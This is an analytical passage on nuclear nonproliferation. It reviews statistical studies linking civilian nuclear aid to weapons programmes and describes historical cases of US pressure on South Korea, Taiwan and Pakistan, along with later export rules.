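Fuhrmann developed the argument at book length in *Atomic Assistance* (2012). According to Miller, he separated the agreements by type and found that those concerned with nuclear power were also associated with a higher likelihood of pursuing weapons. Fuhrmann argued that "proliferation-proof" nuclear aid does not exist, and that the main suppliers should reconsider their willingness to help other countries develop nuclear programmes at all.

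An agreement is an imperfect measure of aid because many agreements lead to very little. Miller found more than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data that had signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. A simple count also gives the Canadian agreement that led to the CIRUS reactor the same weight as one that led to a few exchange visits.

Even the number of agreements is uncertain. James Keeley, a political scientist at the University of Calgary, began collecting them in the mid-1980s. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Keeley, 2024) has 4,844 entries, compared with 2,269 in the 2009 version. Keeley advises researchers to discard the older list and update any results that depend on it. The new list also has gaps, especially for agreements recorded in Russian, Chinese and Arabic sources, and he warns that an agreement's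 existence does not mean that anything is happening under it.

Gaps in the lists of agreements could lead a study to understate or overstate the link between civilian aid and weapons programmes. Random errors usually make a correlation look weaker than it is. But historians may have searched harder for agreements with countries suspected of wanting a bomb, which would make the link look stronger than it was.

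### Kroenig's narrower measure

*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) appeared in the same journal as Fuhrmann's article. It contains criticism of the article by Bluth, Matthew Kroenig, Rensselaer Lee and William Sailor, along with Fuhrmann's reply. Kroenig, a political scientist then at Georgetown University, had already published a study that categorised nuclear aid very differently.

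In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) counted only sensitive nuclear assistance: help with weapon design, help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants, or transfers of significant amounts of weapons-grade material. He excluded scientific exchanges, uranium prospecting, fuel services, and research and power reactors because he considered them less relevant to a weapons programme. His measure therefore leaves out most of what the United States offered under Atoms for Peace.

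Kroenig found twelve countries that had received sensitive assistance by 2000. Three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan), or 25%, had acquired nuclear weapons by then, compared with six of the roughly 140 other countries in his data, or about 4%.

Many of those other countries were poor and had no rival, so Kroenig used a model that estimates a country's risk of acquiring a bomb in any given year after allowing for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Sensitive assistance raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times what it would have been without it. He then looked only at 18 countries that had weapons programmes, which excluded countries that never wanted a bomb. Among these, assistance more than quadrupled the risk, raising it by 338%.

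Both estimates are very imprecise. Kroenig's standard errors imply a 95% range from about 2.3 to 28 times for the first and about 1.1 to 17 times for the second. His main model has nine explanatory variables and at most nine acquisitions to explain, while a common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events per variable.

Kroenig also tried to correct for differences between recipients and other countries. About three-quarters of his rows for recipients came from industrialised countries, compared with less than a quarter of the rest, and recipients were nearly three times as likely to have a rival. He matched each recipient's row with the most similar row from a country that had received no assistance. The two groups were then almost the same on his measures, and the estimated increase in risk rose to more than 1,200%. However, matching can only balance what a researcher has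 measured, and Kroenig had no measure of how much each government wanted a bomb. France, for example, built Dimona for a government that was looking for a route to one.

The results also depend on what counts as sensitive assistance. Kroenig does not list India or Yugoslavia, although both had foreign help with reprocessing. Including India would strengthen the link because India built a bomb, while including Yugoslavia, which did not, would weaken it.

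Kroenig lists North Korea as a recipient of Pakistani enrichment technology. The country first tested a bomb in 2006, six years after his data end, so extending the data would strengthen the correlation between receiving such aid and acquiring a bomb. But that bomb used plutonium, so the enrichment aid did not cause the first test.

Still, the historical record supports Kroenig's main finding better than these small numbers. Lanzhou and Dimona, both built with sensitive assistance, supplied the material for the first Chinese and Israeli bombs. Most training agreements have no comparable record linking them to a weapon, so Fuhrmann's broader finding depends much more on the statistics.

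### Fuel-cycle projects from the IAEA

In their 2014 article *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow studied aid from the IAEA instead of aid from individual states. They counted technical cooperation projects related to the fuel cycle, which runs from uranium mining through fuel production to the handling of used fuel. Counting projects avoids one weakness of counting agreements, because each project is a specific piece of help. Counting only fuel-cycle projects also leaves out the agency's large programmes in medicine and farming.

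In their model, an increase from 0.7 to 4.1 fuel-cycle projects raised the predicted risk of starting a weapons programme from 0.14% a year to 0.75%. The risk rose more than fivefold, but from a very low level. Over ten years, the lower rate implies a 1.4% chance of starting a programme and the higher rate about 7%.

Bilateral aid was no longer statistically significant in this analysis, though this does not prove that it had no effect. One possible reason for the change is that a project on uranium processing brings a country closer to fissile material than a typical agreement between governments does. Another is that the countries with many bilateral agreements also had many IAEA projects, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

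The IAEA does not choose projects at random either, since governments ask for them, and a government that wanted a bomb might ask for more help with the fuel cycle. Researchers can check for this by reversing the model to test whether countries that already had weapons programmes later received more projects than other countries. If they did, some of the aid resulted from the interest in weapons rather than causing it. Researchers can also exclude aid that came too late to have started a weapons programme, such as the reprocessing fellowships that the IAEA gave Indians in the year after India's nuclear explosion.

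It is much harder to exclude aid that a government sought before its programme officially began. Miller predicts each programme's start from the reactors a country had the year before, but a year is a short time in nuclear planning. Bhabha had the military uses in mind from the beginning, so the fact that India received CIRUS long before it decided to build a device does not show that the aid caused the decision.

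### Miller's test of nuclear power programmes

Miller asked whether countries with nuclear power programmes were more likely to seek or get a bomb, a narrower question than Fuhrmann's. He counted power reactors but left out research reactors, for three reasons. Governments were then debating whether power reactors would spread weapons in the Middle East, where several countries already had research reactors. Many countries with research reactors, such as Ghana, Jamaica and Norway, never built a power station. Power programmes are also much larger, with more foreign trade to lose.

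These reasons suit his question, but his study does not directly refute Fuhrmann's, because its measure leaves out research reactors, training and hot cells. One of the excluded reactors is CIRUS, the best-documented case of a civilian gift producing a bomb.

Miller first compared the raw rates at which countries started weapons programmes. The rate was 0.25% a year for countries without an operating power reactor and 0.17% for countries with one. When he also counted reactors under construction, the order reversed, with 0.20% for countries without a reactor and 0.51% for countries with one. The p-value for the second comparison was 0.10, which means that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in ten if reactors made no difference. Researchers usually look for a p-value below 0.05. If the gap were real and lasted thirty years, about 14% of countries with a reactor built or under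 construction would start a programme, against 6% of the others.

Much of the gap disappeared when Miller controlled for income and industry. The odds ratio fell to 1.4, meaning that countries with a nuclear power programme had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference far from statistically significant. In the same model, substantial industry multiplied the odds by 7.24. Across nine versions of the model, the estimated effect of nuclear power was negative in seven and statistically significant in none. Restricting the data to the years after 1968 or using other researchers' lists of weapons programmes gave similar results.

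Miller deliberately did not control for cooperation agreements, sensitive assistance or a country's nuclear skills. A power programme may bring all of these, and if it leads to a bomb, it probably does so through them. Controlling for them would hide the effect he was looking for. His failure to find that effect is therefore more informative than it would have been with those controls.

Miller explains the result by two political effects that offset the technical help. One is that a power programme attracts attention. He examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were seeking weapons. For countries with power programmes, analysts underestimated progress in 14.8% of assessments, overestimated it in 48.1% and were correct in about 37%. For the other countries, the figures were 51.5%, 15.2% and about 33%. Analysts were therefore hardly more accurate about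 countries with power programmes, but they were more alarmed about them, which may be enough to bring pressure. Miller adds that officials may have declassified an unrepresentative set of assessments.

The other effect is that a country with power reactors has more to lose by seeking weapons, because most such countries depend on foreign fuel and equipment. Countries with power programmes faced American sanctions in 29% of the years in which they sought weapons, compared with 8.9% for countries without them. Miller argues that the threat of losing nuclear trade helped to restrain South Korea, Taiwan and Sweden, where planners had once expected the power programme to also produce plutonium for bombs.

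Miller's advice to suppliers is almost the opposite of Fuhrmann's. He wants the United States to recover its place as a nuclear exporter, because exports give it leverage. His data only partly support that advice. They suggest that power programmes did little harm while the United States dominated the trade and grew more willing to threaten its customers, but the same may not be true of exports from a supplier that makes no such threats.

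### How both findings can be true

Some of the same countries count for Fuhrmann's argument and against the view that Miller tested. Miller names 24 countries that signed a nuclear power agreement between 1945 and 2003 but never began building a power reactor in that period. Five of them (Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria) are also among the seven countries he lists as having no power programme at any point while they sought weapons. These five can appear in a study of agreements as recipients that sought a bomb, depending on when they signed, but in a study of reactors they appear as countries that sought one without civilian power.

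Miller thinks the political restraints are much stronger on a power programme than on a small agreement or an IAEA project. Cancelling an agreement that has delivered little would barely hurt the recipient, while cutting off the fuel for its power stations could damage its economy. This is plausible, and it would explain why smaller forms of aid show a link with weapons and reactors do not.

Selection would also explain this pattern. A government that mainly wants a bomb can sign agreements, send students abroad and ask for help with the fuel cycle without paying for a power station, so a government that does pay for one probably wants the electricity. None of the five countries built a bomb, so if their agreements did encourage them to try, the help was not enough for them to succeed.

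### What one case can change

With about 15 programme starts, reclassifying one country can change the result. Miller's percentages imply that about four starts came from countries with power programmes and 11 from countries without, if reactors under construction count as a power programme. The table shows the results of the same statistical test when one start is moved from one group to the other.

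| Version | Starts with a power programme | Starts without one | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Miller coded it | 4 in 780 country-years (0.51%) | 11 in 5,418 (0.20%) | 0.10 |
| One start moved out | 3 in 779 (0.39%) | 12 in 5,419 (0.22%) | 0.39 |
| One start moved in | 5 in 781 (0.64%) | 10 in 5,417 (0.18%) | 0.02 |

The link is not statistically significant after one change, but it is after the other. The p-values are only a rough guide because the test is unreliable with so few cases, but they show that little evidence separates the two conclusions.

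Iran is the obvious case to remove, because work on its Bushehr power station began in 1975 but had stopped by the time Iran started its weapons programme during the war with Iraq. When Miller dropped Iran from his simplest model, the odds ratio fell from about 2.7 to 2.1 and the p-value rose from 0.09 to 0.26.

Only one of the 15 weapons programmes started in a country with an operating reactor, but that count depends on when Pakistan's KANUPP station is treated as operating. Miller uses December 1972, eleven months after Pakistan's weapons programme began, but the reactor first ran in 1971. Using the earlier date would give two starts in 593 country-years with an operating reactor (0.34%) and 13 in 5,605 without (0.23%). Countries with operating reactors would then appear slightly more likely to start a weapons programme instead of slightly less likely, though neither difference is close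 to statistically significant.

The evidence on success is even thinner. Of the 17 countries that sought weapons from 1954 onwards, three of the eight without a power programme at the end of their effort got a bomb (37.5%), compared with four of the nine with one (44%). Miller counted North Korea as having no power programme because it had no working power station, although a foreign consortium had briefly started to build one there. If he had counted it as having a programme, the success rates would have been 29% without one and 50% with one.

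Even that larger gap is not statistically significant. Seven of the 17 countries built a bomb, and six of those seven would have needed power programmes for the result to reach the usual threshold in the test Miller used. A power programme could therefore have substantially improved a country's chances without the effect showing up in this comparison. Other researchers' lists of weapons programmes show no clear advantage for either group, and on one of them the countries without power programmes did better regardless of how North Korea is classified.

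With so few cases, studies can find false effects as well as miss real ones. Miller notes that quantitative studies have reported more than thirty significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, about twice the number of programme starts in his data. Researchers who try many variables on the same few countries will find some that fit by chance. A single significant result for agreements or IAEA projects therefore deserves less confidence than it would in a field with hundreds of cases.

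### Who received aid

Suppliers also had their own reasons for choosing recipients. In separate work on the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that states gave civilian nuclear aid to strengthen their allies and to improve relations with their enemies' enemies. Democracies also tended to help other democracies.

These preferences distort the correlation in opposite directions. An ally that already has American nuclear protection has less need for a bomb, so aid to allies makes civilian aid look safer than it is. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has at least one hostile state to worry about, so aid to such countries makes civilian aid look more dangerous than it is. Controls for alliances and rivalries correct for some of this, but a variable that records only whether a country has a rival doesn't measure how threatened its government feels.

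Refusals could also bias the evidence. If suppliers kept reactors from the countries most likely to misuse them, the countries that got reactors would have unusually good records. Miller found little sign of this bias for power stations. The United States and others tried to stop Libya and Iran from building them, but succeeded only with Libya, and both countries had already begun weapons programmes. He argues that refusals were rare because Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both promised help with peaceful technology. Suppliers refused to provide enrichment and reprocessing plants more often, so the bias could be larger in studies of sensitive assistance.

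Countries that build power stations might be easier to influence for other reasons. Miller's evidence on this is mixed. These countries were less open to trade than others and less likely to receive American aid, which should have made them harder to pressure, but they were more likely to have a nuclear-armed ally. Researchers cannot run a randomised experiment to settle the question.

Selection probably explains much of Fuhrmann's broad correlation, because governments interested in weapons had reasons to sign civilian nuclear agreements, and many of those agreements delivered little. Selection is a weaker objection to Kroenig's result. Recipients of sensitive assistance often wanted a bomb already, but they still needed plants to produce fissile material, and the assistance supplied those plants.

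### Civilian programmes and latency

All these studies count countries that started a weapons programme or got a bomb, but not those that came much closer to a bomb and stopped. Miller cites data collected by Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach on 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing facilities without acquiring weapons. Fifteen of them had nuclear power programmes, and ten of those, including Belgium, Canada, Japan and the Netherlands, never pursued a weapon by Way's definition.

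Part of this connection is unsurprising, since a country with power stations has a use for enriched fuel. But it means a power programme can raise a country's latency even if it does not make a weapons programme more likely. Miller accepts this but considers it much less serious than the spread of actual weapons, because a country that could build a bomb does not yet have one. He also thinks several of these countries stopped short of building weapons because of intelligence and the threat of sanctions.

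Other researchers have suggested that latency itself brings advantages, such as more bargaining power and some protection from attack. Latency also shortens the warning that other governments would get. According to Kroenig's list, France began helping Japan with reprocessing in 1971. Japan has never sought a weapon, so every outcome entry for it is zero, despite its high latency.

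## How suppliers stopped reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan

In the 1970s South Korea and Taiwan tried to acquire reprocessing technology, and both backed down after the United States threatened to stop supporting their nuclear power programmes. These are the strongest cases for the view that civilian nuclear trade can restrain weapons programmes. But both governments also relied on American military protection, which may partly explain why they backed down, and both later did some of the work they had agreed to give up.

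### How dependence gives a supplier leverage

A nuclear power station needs new fuel every year or two, along with spare parts and technical help, for decades. A government that has borrowed heavily to build one and planned its electricity supply around it has a lot to lose if the supplier stops deliveries, and it may find few other sellers. In 2017 Miller counted twelve countries that made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind, while thirty-one countries ran nuclear power stations. A customer could build its own enrichment plant, but that would make other governments more suspicious.

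A threat to stop supplies is likely to work when:

believed chance of a cut-off × cost of the cut-off > value of the forbidden plant

The recipient loses little by defying the supplier if another country will sell the same things on easier terms. It will doubt the threat if the supplier needs its help with something else. A government that thinks only a bomb can save it may want the plant so much that no loss of trade would change its mind. For the threat to work, the recipient must also expect the supplier to relent once it complies. According to Miller, South African leaders did not expect this because the sanctions against them were also a response to apartheid.

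Suppliers sometimes deliberately encouraged customers to depend on them. Swedish planners had hoped to get plutonium for bombs from heavy-water power reactors, but by 1963 they had found that reactors running on enriched uranium and ordinary water would be cheaper. The United States was keeping the price of enriched uranium low, partly to steer customers towards such reactors, because buyers of the fuel had to accept American inspections.

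Early American pressure on South Korea was commercial. In July 1969 the US secretary of state told the embassy in Seoul to warn officials that the Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, would not lend the same money for other projects if a non-American company won the contract for the country's first nuclear power station, according to Multinational Monitor (1982). The American company Westinghouse won it. Six years later, the bank's financing for a second reactor became Washington's main means of pressure.

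### Why Park wanted a reprocessing plant

South Korean President Park Chung-hee started a secret nuclear weapons program, Project 890, in the early 1970s. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American records, connects the program with President Richard Nixon's decision in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. Park feared that the United States would abandon him. In June 1975, soon after South Vietnam fell, he told the Washington Post that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear weapons if it lost American nuclear protection (*Falling-out of Nuclear Suppliers*).

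In the autumn of 1974 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, received a secret report that Park had ordered his scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. American analysts first thought South Korea could have a bomb by 1980 if it broke its safeguards. A fuller study in January 1975 estimated that it could have both weapons and missiles within ten years.

South Korea needed a reactor and a reprocessing plant to make plutonium, and it tried to buy them from different suppliers. It was negotiating with Canada for CANDU power reactors, which use natural uranium and heavy water, and also hoped for an NRX research reactor, the design Canada had given India. It wanted a pilot reprocessing plant from the French company Saint-Gobain, which had also supplied Israel's plant at Dimona. According to Burr, France had agreed to the sale before India's nuclear explosion in May 1974, although French officials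 were still calling the talks preliminary that winter. South Korea had a contract by 1975.

Korean officials described the plant as a training laboratory. Their ambassador in Washington, Hahm Pyong-choon, argued in October 1975 that it was too small to produce weapons material. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, or two and a half significant quantities. Hahm conceded that the point was "devastating".

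### How three suppliers closed the route

Canada was the first to apply pressure. Embarrassed by India's use of CIRUS, it refused to sell South Korea a power reactor unless the country ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The National Assembly approved ratification in March 1975, and a Canadian diplomat told the Americans that Park had agreed largely because of the reactor sale.

Ratification alone did not stop the weapons effort. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) found that talks with France continued and that Korean officials still thought they might get the NRX reactor, though Canadian officials considered the sale unlikely. Seoul could even cite the treaty to defend reprocessing, because the treaty allowed it under inspection.

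The United States and Canada next secured the right to forbid reprocessing of any fuel used in reactors they supplied. South Korea could still have bought the French plant, but it would have had little fuel it could legally reprocess there. The right did not cover reactors bought from France, however, and by November 1975 French companies were discussing such sales with Korean officials.

In August the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, asked Seoul to cancel the plant. The Koreans refused twice, in September and October. They offered to let American inspectors in, and asked why Washington objected to their small plant when Japan was buying a much larger one from France. Sneider answered that Japan did not face a hostile army across a ceasefire line. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official, had already explained that inspections would not solve the problem, because Washington was worried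 about having any plutonium plant in South Korea.

American officials disagreed about what to do next. *Korean Reprocessing*, a November memorandum to Kissinger from Habib and Lord (1975), set out three options: accept the plant with extra controls, ask for a delay, or demand cancellation more forcefully. Sneider favoured a delay of two or three years, with a hint that Washington understood Park's interest in a future weapons option. Habib and Lord objected that this would condone the weapons plan. The State Department's science bureau was less sure that Park had firmly decided on a bomb, and questioned how hard the United States could fairly press a treaty member over a small plant with a plausible peaceful use.

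Habib and Lord recommended threatening to withdraw the administration's request to Congress for $249 million in financing for Kori-2, the second American reactor, if South Korea went ahead. According to another document published by the National Security Archive, the financing consisted of a $132 million loan and $117 million in credits and guarantees. The threat was credible because congressional committees had already indicated that they would probably refuse the money unless South Korea cancelled the plant. Their plan ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts, ending all private nuclear trade or threatening the military alliance.

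Kissinger approved a tougher approach on 2 December. Two days later, Lord and Miller (1975) suggested in their talking points, *Your Meetings with the French and Canadian Ambassadors on Korean Reprocessing*, that Canada use its reactor sales and credits as leverage. The United States also told France that it had firmly concluded South Korea had a secret weapons programme. France had already agreed not to object if South Korea cancelled the reprocessing deal, provided that Saint-Gobain got compensation. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, said that reprocessing sales made little money anyway.

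South Korea gave in within about two months. *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* (Cleary, 2012) dates the cancellation to December 1975. Yoon (2008) describes it as an indefinite postponement, after which South Korea signed for the Canadian power reactor on 26 January 1976. Kissinger agreed with Canada's foreign minister that they had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. South Korea did not formally suspend the weapons programme until December 1976.

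### South Korea's later experiments

Stopping the plant did not change Park's reasons for wanting it, as two of Kissinger's staff had warned in July 1975. Korean interest in nuclear weapons revived in 1977, when President Jimmy Carter planned to withdraw all American ground troops from South Korea. *Atomic Assurance* (Lanoszka, 2018) describes a meeting that year at which a Korean nuclear scientist suggested that the United States give his country the same nuclear protection it gave Japan. South Korea already had that protection, and American nuclear weapons were based there. The ambassador was dismayed that senior Koreans understood so little about the risks of a weapons programme. Carter eventually dropped the withdrawal plan.

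Korean scientists also kept looking for acceptable ways to work with used fuel. The Carter administration let South Korea import a laboratory for examining used fuel and asked only for limits on the laboratory's size. Staff there could practise one stage of reprocessing. In the early 1980s South Korea and Canada studied recovering plutonium from the used fuel of light-water reactors and burning it in a CANDU reactor. American objections ended that work in about 1984.

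In 2004, after accepting stricter reporting rules, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated plutonium in 1982 and enriched uranium with lasers in 2000 without declaring either experiment. They had separated about 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than one ten-thousandth of a significant quantity, and enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium to an average of 10%, with some of it reaching 77%. These amounts were far too small for a bomb, and the government said it had not authorised the work. The IAEA's board expressed serious concern but did not report South Korea to the Security Council. American and Canadian pressure had kept South Korea from getting a reprocessing plant, but inspectors had missed small experiments for up to 22 years.

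### Taiwan and the Canadian reactor

Taiwan became interested in nuclear weapons after China's first test in 1964. In 1969 it bought a 40-megawatt NRX reactor from Canada. The Taiwan Research Reactor, as it was called, started up in 1973 at the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, near a military research centre. Like CIRUS, it could make roughly one significant quantity of plutonium a year, but it was under IAEA inspection.

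Canada could do little about the reactor once it was running, because it had broken off diplomatic relations with Taiwan in 1970 to recognise the government in Beijing. The United States had much more influence. In the early 1970s it helped block Taiwan's purchase of a reprocessing plant from a West German company, but Taiwan built its own small reprocessing laboratory.

In September 1976, after American protests and press reports of secret reprocessing, Taiwan promised in writing not to reprocess fuel. American experts who visited early in 1977 were not satisfied, and Washington demanded that Taiwan close the laboratory, end related research and shut down the reactor while inspectors checked its fuel. Taiwan agreed. It dismantled the laboratory and sent plutonium to the United States, but later restarted the reactor.

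Taiwan's dependence on American nuclear fuel influenced this decision. Taiwan imported more than 80% of its energy, mostly oil, and had ordered American power reactors to reduce those imports. Miller cites an account of a 1977 meeting at which most officials said Taiwan had to accept the American terms. They expected nuclear power to supply half the island's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel.

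Research resumed in the 1980s. By 1987 the institute was building new hot cells, where staff could reprocess fuel. Its deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been passing information to the CIA for several years. In January 1988 the agency helped him and his family leave for the United States, and American officials used his evidence to confront Taiwan's government. President Chiang Ching-kuo died that month, so his successor, Lee Teng-hui, faced the crisis almost as soon as he took office.

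This time Taiwan shut down the reactor permanently, removed its heavy water and dismantled the unfinished reprocessing equipment. It also sent used fuel from the reactor to the United States. The shutdown removed Taiwan's source of plutonium for weapons. In 1977 the United States had left the reactor in place and relied mainly on a promise. Taiwan broke that promise even though it depended on imported fuel, and the United States needed an informant to prove it.

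### Nuclear trade or military protection

Bell (2023) lists South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that scholars say the United States coerced or persuaded into giving up work on nuclear weapons. Those scholars disagree about which threat mattered most. Cleary gives most of the credit to the American alliance with South Korea. More than 40,000 American troops remained there, and he writes that American officials threatened to withdraw them. South Korea also relied on American arms, and the United States was its largest trading partner.

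Under the November 1975 plan, however, officials would not threaten the alliance, but they would stress that cancelling the plant was of "key importance" to the overall relationship with the United States. Park therefore faced a definite threat to his reactor financing and a vaguer one to his protection. Losing the financing would have been serious, since the price of oil had risen steeply in 1973 and South Korea was counting on nuclear power. He might have been able to replace his American reactors with French ones, but he probably did not try partly because no other country could replace the American army.

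Nuclear trade also let the United States put pressure on an ally without making it less safe, for example by withholding a loan. Lanoszka considers such economic and technological pressure the best tool available to a protecting state, because a government that wants a bomb out of fear of abandonment will want it even more if its protector threatens to leave. The United States could also carry out a threat over the loan with little harm to itself, whereas leaving South Korea undefended would have damaged its own interests.

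Taiwan's case gives this view some support. By 1977 the United States was moving towards diplomatic relations with China, and it ended its defence treaty with Taiwan soon afterwards. Because the American commitment was already in doubt, a threat to end it should have carried less weight, while Taiwan's need for reactor fuel was growing. But Taiwan still wanted American weapons and political support, and officials at the 1977 meeting may have mentioned fuel because it was the easiest reason to give for backing down.

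Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, treats economic and military dependence as parts of the same vulnerability. He compiled a new list of American sanctions over nuclear weapons, studied countries from 1950 to 2000 and examined South Korea and Taiwan in detail. He found that since the late 1970s sanctions had failed to stop existing weapons programmes but had deterred dependent countries from starting new ones. Sanctions therefore look less effective than they are, because the United States never has to impose them on the governments that fear them most. Those that do start programmes are mostly isolated and have little to lose from sanctions.

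South Korea and Taiwan seem to contradict the first part of this finding, since both had programmes under way when they gave in. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, a dissertation with a similar thesis, argues that a threat can stop an existing programme if the government depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions when it began. Park fits this description. According to Cleary, he and his advisers had looked at Israel and hoped Washington would eventually accept a South Korean bomb too.

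Lanoszka doubts that these two cases taught other governments much, because the United States applied the pressure quietly. That is a fair objection, but newspapers had reported the French contract by late 1975, and Congress passed laws in 1976 and 1977 threatening to cut aid over enrichment and reprocessing. A harder problem for Miller's finding is that countries dependent on the United States often had its protection too, and statistics can't fully separate the effect of fearing sanctions from the effect of feeling protected.

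### Why pressure failed in Pakistan

Pakistan also had ties to the United States and a French contract for a reprocessing plant, but it acquired nuclear weapons. The table shows how its position differed from South Korea's and Taiwan's.

| | South Korea, 1975 | Taiwan, 1977 | Pakistan, 1976–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power programme at risk | American and Canadian reactors on order | American reactors expected to supply half the electricity | One Canadian reactor, already cut off from supplies |
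| American protection | Treaty and more than 40,000 troops | Treaty in doubt | No guarantee against India |
| Another route to weapons material | Possible French reactors | Reactor already running | Centrifuges |
| Result | Cancelled the plant | Dismantled the laboratory, later resumed work | Lost the plant, built centrifuges |

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto had started the programme after India defeated Pakistan in 1971. In 1976 President Gerald Ford asked him to give up the French plant, and his administration offered to sell Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft if he did, but Bhutto refused. Cleary explains that the threat to withhold weapons had little effect because Pakistan had received few American weapons in the years before. Ford was also unwilling to give Pakistan a security guarantee, the one thing that might have made it want a bomb less.

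Pressure on the supplier worked, and France withdrew in 1978. American intelligence thought this would sharply reduce the chance of a Pakistani explosive programme. But A. Q. Khan was already building centrifuges, and the United States cut aid in 1979 when it understood how far he had got. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, Washington needed Pakistan's help against them. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan turned down as too little. The Reagan administration then agreed to a larger package and got an exception to the sanctions law. Pakistani leaders could reasonably conclude that Washington would tolerate their programme.

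The United States also failed to stop West Germany, a close ally, from selling Brazil reactors and enrichment and reprocessing technology under a 1975 agreement. Ford and Kissinger got the two countries to accept wider safeguards but did not raise the sale in their meetings with the German chancellor, because they wanted his help on other matters. Carter objected more strongly in 1977, but the Germans went ahead. Brazil got little useful technology from the deal, mainly because the German enrichment process worked poorly and the costs were too high. It later mastered enrichment in its own secret programme.

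These failures suggest that nuclear trade gives a supplier leverage only over a country that badly wants to keep its nuclear power programme, and only when the supplier's other interests do not conflict with using it. In South Korea, preventing a bomb and keeping the region stable were the same goal. In Taiwan, the pressure partly removed a danger that another supplier, Canada, had created by providing the reactor that produced the plutonium.

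### South Korea's request for enrichment and reprocessing

South Korea still needs American consent to enrich or reprocess nuclear material that the United States supplied, and it has tried for years to loosen this restriction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. and South Korean Cooperation in the World Nuclear Energy Market* describes South Korea's request for better terms before an older agreement expired. South Korea particularly wanted to develop pyroprocessing, which recovers plutonium mixed with other elements instead of in pure form. According to Park, Pomper and Scheinman, South Korea has argued that the product is unsuitable for weapons and that pyroprocessing should not count as reprocessing. Critics reply that a country with such a plant would be closer to pure plutonium than one that left its used fuel alone. A new agreement in 2015 allowed some research and set up a joint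 commission to consider further requests, but it did not give general permission.

The United States changed its position in 2025. President Donald Trump met President Lee Jae-myung in South Korea that October, and in November the two governments issued a joint fact sheet saying that the United States "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, consistent with their nuclear agreement and American law. The United States also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The fact sheet did not settle what plants South Korea could build, where they would be or who would control them. The submarines raise a separate problem because the civilian agreement bars military use of American nuclear material.

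South Korea has stronger civilian reasons for enrichment and reprocessing plants than it had in 1975. It now runs a large fleet of reactors, must store their used fuel and wants to depend less on foreign enrichment. But it also faces a nuclear-armed North Korea, and many South Koreans want their own bomb, so such a plant would raise its latency more than the French pilot plant would have. If the United States consented, it would also give up some of the leverage that worked in 1975, since a country that enriches its own uranium has less to fear from a fuel cut-off. It would still have leverage over South Korea's reactor exports, because the country's main export design derives from an American one and can't be exported without American permission.

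## Export rules and safeguards after 1974

The United States stopped reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan by pressuring one government at a time, and in South Korea it needed help from Canada and France. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the main suppliers began to agree on common rules, so that a buyer turned away by one could not go to another. They revised these rules several times over the next four decades, usually after a country found a way around them.

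### Inspecting one item at a time

In the 1960s the IAEA inspected only what each agreement listed. Its first safeguards rules, in 1961, applied to reactors of less than 100 megawatts. The agency extended them to larger reactors in 1964 and to reprocessing plants in 1966. If an agreement listed a reactor, inspectors could follow its fuel and the plutonium in it wherever the recipient took them. They had no right to inspect an unlisted reactor, even a similar one that the same engineers built next door. By the early 1970s inspectors were visiting the power stations that India had bought from the United States and Canada, while CIRUS and the Trombay reprocessing plant ran without inspection.

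The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, required members without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material, including anything it produces itself. Members could still sell reactors and fuel to countries outside the treaty as long as the IAEA inspected the nuclear material involved. In 1974 Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the treaty, and each could buy a power station under IAEA inspection and still build its own plant without inspection.

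### The London guidelines

In 1974 a committee of treaty members published a list of equipment they would export only under safeguards. France, a major exporter, had not joined the treaty and took no part. The United States therefore brought together a separate group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first meeting was held in secret in London in April 1975. Its first members were Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United States and West Germany. The group had grown to fifteen governments by early 1978, when it published its guidelines through the IAEA.

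Several of the guidelines dealt directly with what India had done. Recipients now had to formally promise not to use an import in any nuclear explosive device, which ruled out the argument that an explosion could be peaceful. Safeguards also had to cover some kinds of technology, not just equipment. If a country imported an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant and then built another of the same type within an agreed period, often twenty years, the second plant counted as a copy and needed inspection. This partly answered Wohlstetter's objection that inspectors cannot follow what an engineer has learned. But the rule did not apply to reactors, so it still would not have covered the copy of a Canadian power reactor that India built at Madras.

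The guidelines asked suppliers to "exercise restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants but did not ban such sales. They also did not require buyers to accept full-scope safeguards, because France and West Germany refused to make that a condition. The guidelines were not a treaty, so each government decided for itself whether a sale complied.

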